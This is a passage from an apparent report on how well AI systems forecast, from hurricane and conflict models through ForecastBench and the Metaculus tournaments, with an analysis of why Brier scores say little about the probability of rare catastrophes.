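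So far the NHC uses AI as an aid. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the centre and its partners tested the new tools before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters then began using them as guidance. Keeping the older, physics-based models also makes statistical sense, because DeepMind's model tends to make different mistakes. When Alet and colleagues added it to a standard blend of the physics-based models, the blend's track error fell by 28% on average.

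Scientists don't fully understand how the model forecasts storm strength so well from such coarse weather data, which Google DeepMind calls an open research question. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation has less force here than for estimates of existential risk, because a forecaster can cite hundreds of scored predictions instead.

Even excellent records don't help much with a forecast that looks too far ahead. A team at Colorado State University predicts each season's total storm energy, a measure that combines the strength and duration of all Atlantic storms. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) compares its outlooks with the result:

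| Forecast issued | Predicted energy, as a share of the average season |
|---|---|
| April | 73% |
| June | 57% |
| July | 41% |
| August | 41% |
| *Actual season* | *16%* |

Only one hurricane formed, the fewest since 1925, because an exceptionally strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes winds around the world) tore developing storms apart. The outlooks show how much less certain forecasts are at five months than at five days, even in a field with some of the best data in the world. They do not test DeepMind's model, which forecasts no more than 15 days ahead.

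### Armed conflict

Records of war are less complete. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo runs with Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. It covers every country, and for Africa and the Middle East it also makes forecasts for squares of land about 55 km across. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose researchers rely mostly on news reports.

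News reports are fairly accurate about the incidents they cover. But they miss incidents that reporters never reach or that editors ignore, according to Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. It is often hard to say what share of the violence in a place goes unreported. Hurricane forecasters have much less of this problem, because satellites photograph a storm whether or not anyone on the ground can safely describe it.

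VIEWS has run two public competitions to find out which methods work. In the earlier one, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models lost to a forecast of no change. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) partly blame the format in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Teams had to give a single number for each place and month, and the best single number for a tense but peaceful country is usually zero, which doesn't show that there is a small chance of war.

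For the second competition, 13 teams submitted whole probability distributions. They used data up to April 2024 to predict each month from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone could know the outcomes. They also made predictions for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year. The organisers ranked the entries mainly by CRPS and compared them with several simple benchmarks. One benchmark predicts no deaths anywhere, which is right for 87% of country-months. Another repeats the last known number. A third, "Conflictology", treats each of a country's monthly death counts from the past 12 months as equally likely for every future month.

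PRIO reported that Conflictology led both the country and local rankings in February 2025, partway through the live test. It was ahead of neural networks and a model that draws on more than six million newspaper articles.

Conflictology has an obvious defect as a warning system. For a country that has had 12 months without a death, it gives war no chance at all. It can still do well in the ranking because the score gives little credit for a correct warning. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance each month of a war that kills 1,000 people in that month. These are the scores of two forecasts:

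| Forecast | Score in a peaceful month | Score if war breaks out | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain peace | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.1 | 980 | 9.9 |

The second forecast is exactly right about the risk, but its average score is only 1% better. A funder who wanted early warning would find it far more useful, yet errors on wars already under way could easily hide the difference in score. The example is invented, but Mittermaier and colleagues also found in simulations that small differences in these scores can reflect large differences in forecast quality.

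They entered the competition themselves and found that their models beat the benchmarks with very few exceptions. Including peaceful countries in the ranking helped the benchmarks, but the team's models were clearly ahead among countries and years with some violence. These results are hard to reconcile with the interim standings. The choice of months and benchmarks may explain some of the disagreement, which shows how much a forecasting system's apparent performance can depend on the cases people use to judge it.

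### Why new wars are harder to predict than old ones

A country at war this month will probably be at war next month. A model can learn this from conflict history alone, which is why a benchmark with no theory of war can do so well. New wars are harder to predict. Poverty, weak institutions and old grievances raise the risk of war, but they change slowly, so they help identify countries at risk but are little help in predicting when fighting will start. Similar conditions also lead to war in one place and not in another. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt.

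There are also few examples to learn from. In the local data, fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any deaths in an average month, and most of those are in wars that had already begun. Hegre and colleagues found in the earlier competition that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. Anyone ranking global catastrophes always faces this problem, because each catastrophe would be a first outbreak.

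Like the hurricane outlooks, conflict forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that uses only the pattern of past violence and still outperforms an older version of VIEWS. Its main measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the places that turn out to be violent are near the top of the model's list. The model scores about 0.6 at the start of its forecast window and below 0.25 by the end. Hurricanes have a short list of possible physical causes, while a new war may depend on what a few leaders decide.

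Governments use VIEWS anyway. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, names Britain, Germany and Canada, but adds that political sensitivities mean PRIO rarely learns what they do with the forecasts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts inform officials' decisions or replace them. The intended use is clearer in a scheme that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization is developing with VIEWS, which would, as far as feasible, feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about funding to prevent food crises. That would be delegation in the strict sense, though people could at least score the forecasts within months.

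### The research literature

Estimating a risk requires finding the evidence first. The research that might bear on existential risk is growing quickly, but a shrinking share of it is relevant, so each useful paper takes more searching to find. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes a system they run from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge to keep up with this research.

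The system searches Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each paper relevant or irrelevant. The bibliography includes papers that deal explicitly with a risk that could kill about ten million people or more, such as a study of how an asteroid might wipe out humanity, but not a study of an old crater's geology. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 papers.

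Shackelford and colleagues then trained a neural network on 80% of the labelled abstracts, using the first 200 words of each, and kept the other 20% for testing. The network estimates the probability that each new paper is relevant, and the user sets the threshold at which the system recommends a paper. A low threshold finds nearly all the relevant papers but also lets in many irrelevant ones. *Recall* is the share of relevant papers that the network finds, and *precision* is the share of its recommendations that are relevant. The last column shows the results of applying each threshold to 2,758 papers that nobody had yet read.

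| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

On the first setting, people read fewer than half of the papers and miss about one relevant paper in 25, though three out of four recommended papers are irrelevant. On the last, they read 9% of the papers and miss half of the relevant ones. High recall looks like the right choice for a funder comparing hazards, because a false alarm wastes a minute of reading, while a missed paper could be the only good study of a neglected danger.

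People still write the search terms, set the rules for relevance and label the examples. Participants receive the network's recommendations in a monthly email, and at least one person must assess a new paper before it enters the bibliography. Scopus contains few books, so someone has to look for those separately.

The labels are the weakest part of the data. For every volunteer who marked a paper relevant, about one other marked the same paper irrelevant. Of 5,961 papers that at least two people had assessed, only 628 had two votes for relevance. The abstracts were reliable records of what the papers were about, but the network was trained to predict a judgement on which people disagreed. A modern language model would probably sort abstracts better than a small network from 2018, but somebody would still have to decide which volunteer was right.

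That disagreement could affect a ranking. Volunteers agreed most about biotechnology, at 74%, and more than average about AI and climate change. Agreement was no better than average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and geological disasters. Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalising these less distinctive risks. A classifier probably learns the clearer categories better, though they did not test this. If so, its errors would fall mostly on the hazards that researchers already find hardest to place. Readers of the finished bibliography would then see fewer papers on those hazards and might conclude that they matter less.

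Shackelford and colleagues would eventually like to build a "Doomsday Database" of evidence on the probability and impact of every class of risk, to help people set priorities. They admit that it is difficult to see how to build one from a bibliography. Finding a paper is much easier than extracting a probability from it. Many of the probabilities in this literature are also opinions rather than observations, and collecting them would only make them easier to compare.

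### What a century without a catastrophe proves

The database has no records of the worst catastrophes because none has happened. A short calculation shows that their absence is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of 100 years without one is (1 − *p*)^100. A common convention is to rule out a value of *p* only if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one that solves

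(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

So a century without an event is compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual chance of almost 3%. The table shows how much the possibilities differ.

| Annual chance | Chance of at least one event per century | Chance of a clean century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 63% | 37% |
| 2.95% | 95% | 5% |
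| 5% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The record rules out only the last row. The 2.95% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and few people would think the chance is that high for any of these hazards. But the remaining rows differ by a factor of almost 300, and much smaller differences can change the order of a risk ranking. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years without an event, so ruling out a chance of 1% per century would take about 30,000 such years.

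For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and those 81 years are compatible with an annual chance of nuclear use of up to 3.6%. The tournament's median forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from superforecasters and 8% from experts, or roughly 0.05% and 0.1% a year. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe would be 96% at the first rate and 92% at the second, so the record barely helps in choosing between them.

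A more capable AI system can't get a tighter limit on the risk from the same record of zero events. It would need other evidence, such as near misses or records of how often individual safeguards fail. It would also have to decide which years to count, because the formula assumes that the risk stays constant. For example, centuries without an engineered pandemic are not evidence of how likely one is now if nobody could have made one then.

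Hurricane forecasting is an encouraging precedent up to a point. Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the usual view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. But their database contains many extreme events, and the Atlantic had three storms of the highest category in 2025 alone. Weak and strong storms also obey the same physics, so a model can learn about one from the other. It is much less clear that we can learn from an ordinary epidemic, or a minor AI accident, how one that threatened civilisation would unfold.

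### Records that only survivors can keep

Natural hazards seem to avoid this problem because their record is much longer. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the same formula would put the chance of natural extinction at no more than about one in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% per century, a limit low enough to be useful in a ranking.

The difficulty is the anthropic shadow, which arises because nobody survives to record their own extinction. Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. Half are safe, with a 10% chance that their people die out over some long period, and half are dangerous, with a 90% chance. At the end, people survive on 900 of the safe planets and 100 of the dangerous ones, and historians on all 1,000 find no extinction of their own people in the record.

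People disagree about what the historians should conclude. One view is that nine in ten survivors live on safe planets, so survival is good evidence of safety. The other is that a historian on either kind of planet was bound to find a clean record, so finding one is no evidence of which kind it is. We can keep the limit of one in 100,000 only if the first view is right. More data about our own past won't settle the dispute, because all of it comes from a planet where people survived.

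The problem is most serious for extinction. Survivors would record a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of such events from recent history is ordinary evidence, subject only to the limits in the table above. Some evidence about extinction also avoids this problem. The Moon's craters would show how often large asteroids pass through this part of space even if one of them had ended human life. Researchers have no comparable record for nuclear war, engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

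## ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup: AI forecasts of events months away

Researchers can score forecasts of near-term events, such as next month's inflation rate, but not forecasts of extinction. AI forecasters, which combine one or more language models with search, data and instructions, now answer thousands of these near-term questions. Most of the evidence about them comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. This is only weak evidence of how well they forecast rare catastrophes, partly because of how the scores are calculated.

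### How ForecastBench works

Earlier researchers tested language models on events that had already happened, and hoped that the models had not seen the answers in training. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe a test that avoids this kind of data leakage by asking only about the future. It works as follows:

1. Every night, a program collects questions of two types. *Dataset questions* come from filling in a template with a public data series, for example whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, for example whether someone will walk on Mars by 2030.
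2. Every two weeks, the program releases a new set. Sets now contain 250 questions of each type, and AI teams get 24 hours to answer.
3. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away.
4. The program scores dataset forecasts as each date arrives. Market questions can stay open for years, so until they resolve it compares each forecast with the latest crowd forecast on the original site.
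5. The two types count equally towards the overall score.

ForecastBench includes ten-year forecasts, which could help show how well AI systems judge long-term risks, but it began in 2024, so those forecasts can't be scored yet. Its first published comparison between people and models covered dates up to 180 days ahead.

The institute also has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, and a good score on easy questions may be less impressive than a mediocre one on hard questions. It therefore uses a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*. For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. If the market price implies a 30% chance of an event that doesn't happen, the market's score is 0.09. A forecaster who said 20% scores 0.04, which is 0.05 better, and one who repeated the market price gets an adjusted score of zero. Dataset questions have no market price, so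 a statistical model estimates how hard each question was from how well all the forecasters did on it.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when the institute asked 39 superforecasters to answer 20 random questions each from a set of 200, over nine days. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. Each question averaged about eight forecasts, and the institute scored the median. It also surveyed 500 members of the public.

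### How the gap closed

*ForecastBench* (2024), the earlier version of the same paper, reported the first results. The superforecasters won easily. The best model matched the public, even though it could see the market prices, which the public could not be expected to study as closely. Giving the models recent news didn't improve their forecasts.

| Date of results | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
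|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 (Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi's system) | 0.017 |

The first row uses ordinary Brier scores and the others use adjusted ones, so only the gaps are roughly comparable across rows. The superforecasters' scores change even though they made all their forecasts in 2024, because more of their questions have resolved and the institute has changed its method.

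The October 2025 results come from *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. They extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The forecaster Nate Silver had recently predicted it would take 10 to 15 years.

About nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and the next were from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was 14% to 16%.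 The questions resolved so far don't separate these systems from the superforecasters, but a test like this can't prove that they are equally good.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly.

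The same announcement included several caveats. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time. The ranking could change as more questions resolve. The margins of error overlap so much that the results fit a tie better than an AI win.

### How the leading system makes a forecast

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports the method that Cassi described to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in January. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves recent material and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at that time) then make separate forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. Cassi has since improved how the system gathers and organises information, but the overall design is similar.

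For market questions, the system then compares its forecast with the market price. If they differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This "crowd adjustment" improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap that remained between the best AI and the superforecasters.

xAI got the same score in January with a much simpler method. It gave Grok the question, let it search the web and run code, and averaged eight forecasts. The elaborate pipeline may therefore matter less than the quality of the underlying model, although Cassi was ahead by July.

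### Is the comparison fair to people?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, doesn't think so. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute had already conceded most of this in its caveats. Adjusting for question difficulty can account for humans and AI systems answering different questions, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do today, when many of them use AI.

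Good Judgment also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone, while research on forecasting shows that teams do better. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that they did not work in teams, which is an exaggeration given the discussion stage in 2024. But the company normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question and lets them update as news arrives, so the test probably understated what they can do.

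A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that comparing one model with a crowd's median favours the humans, because the median is usually more accurate than the individuals in the crowd. That was a fair complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies much less to Cassi's system, which combines several models' forecasts.

The mix of questions matters more for long-term risks. Good Judgment notes that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions, because anyone with the right records can answer them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a rival AI system, similarly criticizes ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings. Such questions have little in common with questions about a new kind of pandemic.

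The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. By early December it had not published any results. Good Judgment expects that a round with the same design would only restart the comparison, and would prefer a continuous contest on questions that real decision-makers choose.

### Beating the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price from ten days before the deadline, and so did the superforecasters. This makes it hard to tell how much of a good score comes from the forecaster's own work. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

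*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much that price helps. The table uses the institute's newer scale, the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The figures cover market questions up to August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
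| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models scored barely better than they would have by answering 50% to every question. With the price, they scored worse than they would have by copying it. The price therefore accounts for most of a basic model's score. These models had no search tools, so the figures don't show how well Cassi's system would do without a price.

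Dominus then tested 527 entrants against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat the market, and Dominus estimates that about two entrants would do so by chance alone.

The test compares entrants' forecasts with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. This makes it slightly harsher than Dominus's description, in which entrants lose to the price they were shown. Even against that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than an entry that simply copied it.

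Dominus also argues that an uncorrected test is appropriate for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human standard since 2024, though only 57 of their market questions have resolved. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for its high scores, and many of the questions behind those scores presumably also went into Dominus's test.

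When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the current price is the right standard for systems with search tools, because they can look it up. Dominus objects to the way other people repeat the institute's cautious claim of parity, not to the claim itself.

Good Judgment cites another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only equalled the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage on a single question is small, since a 92% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and a perfect score is zero.

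Good Judgment concludes that an AI anchored to market data can't avoid following the market when it overreacts, but some AI forecasters evidently can, because they make money by betting against prices. According to the Hindustan Times, one of the developers of a system called Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Those profits don't contradict Dominus's result, since a bettor can choose the few questions where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench requires an answer to every question. Reported profits may also be unrepresentative, because people who lost money with similar systems have less reason to publicize it.

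No market offers a useful price for human extinction, so an AI forecaster ranking long-term risks would have to work without the market prices it gets on half of ForecastBench's questions. This is a serious problem because those prices improve its forecasts.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus's comparisons avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Its Pro forecasters, chosen for their track records, answer new questions each season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the AI systems. In the spring 2026 comparison, ten Pros and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they could use slightly newer information.

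Metaculus scores a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. The bots' score is 100 × ln(bot probability ÷ Pro probability). If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the Pros gave it 66%, and it happens, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
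| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. Neither the Pros' summer lead nor the small change since spring was statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July, Good Judgment was still citing the Pros' large margins over AI as evidence of human superiority, but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

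Individual Pros still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The bots probably caught up as a team because their mistakes differed enough to cancel out, while the Pros had already discussed their forecasts and had less to gain from averaging. But adding more bots eventually lowered the team's score, so the quality of the forecasts matters as well as their number. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

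The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

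The result surprised Metaculus's users, who had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Humans had taken the top two places in spring. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup is therefore better evidence that AI systems belong in the top group than that they lead it. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

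Some former sceptics now accept that AI is close to the best human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now hard for skilled forecasters to beat.

It is less clear whether AI will pull far ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is random and people are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten calls this a great test case. The current tie fits their prediction, but we would also see a tie if AI were on its way to overtaking human forecasters.

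A tie is already useful because AI forecasts are cheaper and faster. Asking a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Governments have started to buy AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government.

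### Why parity says little about rare risks

Because ForecastBench uses the Brier score, a forecaster can match the superforecasters on it and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of every catastrophe.

Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The event happens with probability *p*, and the forecaster then scores (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the score is *q*². The average score is therefore

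*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the expected penalty due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second, (*q* − *p*)², is the expected penalty for giving the wrong probability. It depends on the difference between *q* and *p*, whereas a risk ranking depends on their ratio.

| True probability | Stated probability | Effect on expected deaths | Brier penalty |
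|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1.26 times too high | 0.017 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 8 times too high | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 times too high | 0.000081 |
| 0.1% | 0% | Hazard disappears from the ranking | 0.000001 |

The penalty in the first row equals the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters in January 2026, which was equivalent to being wrong by 13 percentage points on every question. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% carries a penalty about 200 times smaller, yet it multiplies the estimate of a hazard's expected deaths by ten.

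The second row uses the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the superforecasters were exactly right, the experts' eightfold error would worsen their expected Brier score by about 0.0007.

These errors are even harder to see in a test with many questions. If ten of ForecastBench's 500 questions concerned hazards with a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who said 1% each time instead of 0.1% would raise their average score by less than 0.000002. The margin of error on the superforecasters' first score was about 0.02, more than 10,000 times larger. ForecastBench includes plenty of unlikely events, since half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but its scores can't show how well a forecaster distinguishes one very small probability from another.

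Metaculus's logarithmic score does better on this point because it depends on ratios. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% lowers the score by about 0.7 points on average, which is more than the summer gap between bots and Pros. The opposite mistake, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, lowers it by about 1.4 points. The Brier score treats the two mistakes as equally bad, though a funder would probably rather overestimate the risk of a catastrophe than underestimate it.

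But changing the scoring rule doesn't provide the missing outcomes. The penalties above are long-run averages, and in spring the margin of error on the 99 questions that bots and Pros both answered was about 3.6 points either way.

People already ask AI forecasters about unlikely events and distant catastrophes. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked the site's new tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. If there is no treaty, both answers will get nearly perfect Brier scores, but the difference would matter a great deal to a campaigner deciding whether the treaty was worth spending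 a million dollars on.

The blog's author, whose movement is putting money into the treaty, decided that the question was unlike those AI forecasters had proved themselves on, and kept hoping. The author admitted that this looked bad, having just written about other people who would refuse to trust such forecasts. Discounting an untested forecast can be sensible, but someone who discounts only the unwelcome ones gets no benefit from asking for them.

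### What a choice between policies would require

To decide what to do, a funder who knows which hazard is worst still needs to know how a policy would change the risk. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming that another occurs.

Language models were poor at a related task in 2024. ForecastBench then included *combination questions*, which paired two events and asked for the probability of both, of neither, and of each without the other. A good answer has to account for how the events are connected, such as the link between a recession and a stock-market record. The superforecasters never answered these questions, so the researchers multiplied their forecasts for the individual events as if the events were unrelated. Even so, the superforecasters did better than the best model, scoring 0.076 to its 0.130 (lower is better), a much wider gap than on ordinary questions.

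The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they had tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. They expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. A better test is due in a few months.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose strict laboratory rules always halve the chance of a pandemic, but governments mostly adopt them after an accident, when the danger is already high. These are invented figures for a single period:

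| Situation | How common | Governments adopt strict rules | Pandemic risk with rules | Pandemic risk without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 20% | 90% of the time | 2% | 4% |
| No accident | 80% | 10% of the time | 0.5% | 1% |

Averaged over both situations, the chance of a pandemic is about 1.5% where governments adopt the rules and 1.1% where they don't. Those forecasts would be correct, but a funder who read the difference as the effect of the rules would oppose a policy that halves the risk. The funder needs a *causal forecast*, which estimates what the policy itself would change.

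One way to get it is to ask for a separate forecast in each situation, as in the table. With many relevant factors, this takes far more questions than people could answer, but an AI forecaster can answer them all. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on someone knowing which factors to include.

Causal forecasts are difficult to check because we only see what happens under the policy a government chose. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe the effect directly. The results may show how much worse AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. Applying them to the real world means assuming that the difference is the same there, even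 though a world with new technologies is much harder to predict than a game with fixed rules.

Forecasts of AI progress are another weak point. Human forecasters badly underestimated it after 2022, and AI forecasters have now made a similar mistake. Earlier in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, during the year, but AI solved one within months.

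Some experts see nothing unusual in this, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. They also say that different AI abilities improve together, so a long list of failed forecasts may reflect one mistake repeated many times. Others suspect the usual method is at fault. Good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when a technology is improving much faster than it did in the past.

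The second explanation is more worrying for ranking risks, because the same tendency would affect estimates of what advanced AI might do. Experts in the institute's 2026 survey attributed a much larger share of catastrophic risk to AI if progress was rapid. An AI forecaster that underestimated the pace of progress could therefore rank AI too low, even if its estimates for every other hazard were correct.

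Telling the forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't fix this. The institute's staff said that asking a system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress makes it raise its estimates for every question about AI, without working out what those views imply. A user could ask for a forecast conditional on superintelligence by 2030, but that requires a skill AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate.

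## Forecasts across decades: a 25-year human record and models trained on old text

AI forecasters have matched the best people on questions that resolve within months, but ranking long-term risks requires probabilities for events decades ahead. No AI system has existed long enough to have a track record over such periods. The human record is small and comes mainly from one study, in which forecasters showed real foresight about the spread of nuclear weapons and much less about changes to borders. Researchers would like to build a similar record for AI quickly by testing it on past events, but today's models were trained on text that describes the outcomes.

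### What people foresaw in 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political forecasts, mostly for one to five years ahead. As a side project, he asked some forecasters about the next 25 years, in 1988 and again in 1997. Both 25-year periods had ended by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

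Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Sudan would break away. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, because it would be unrealistic to expect anyone to predict who will be president in 25 years.

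Specialists had worked or written on the subject, while generalists were highly educated people from other fields. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, and includes two simple rules for comparison. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates that later changed, which nobody could have known at the time.

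| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | "No change" | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
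| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

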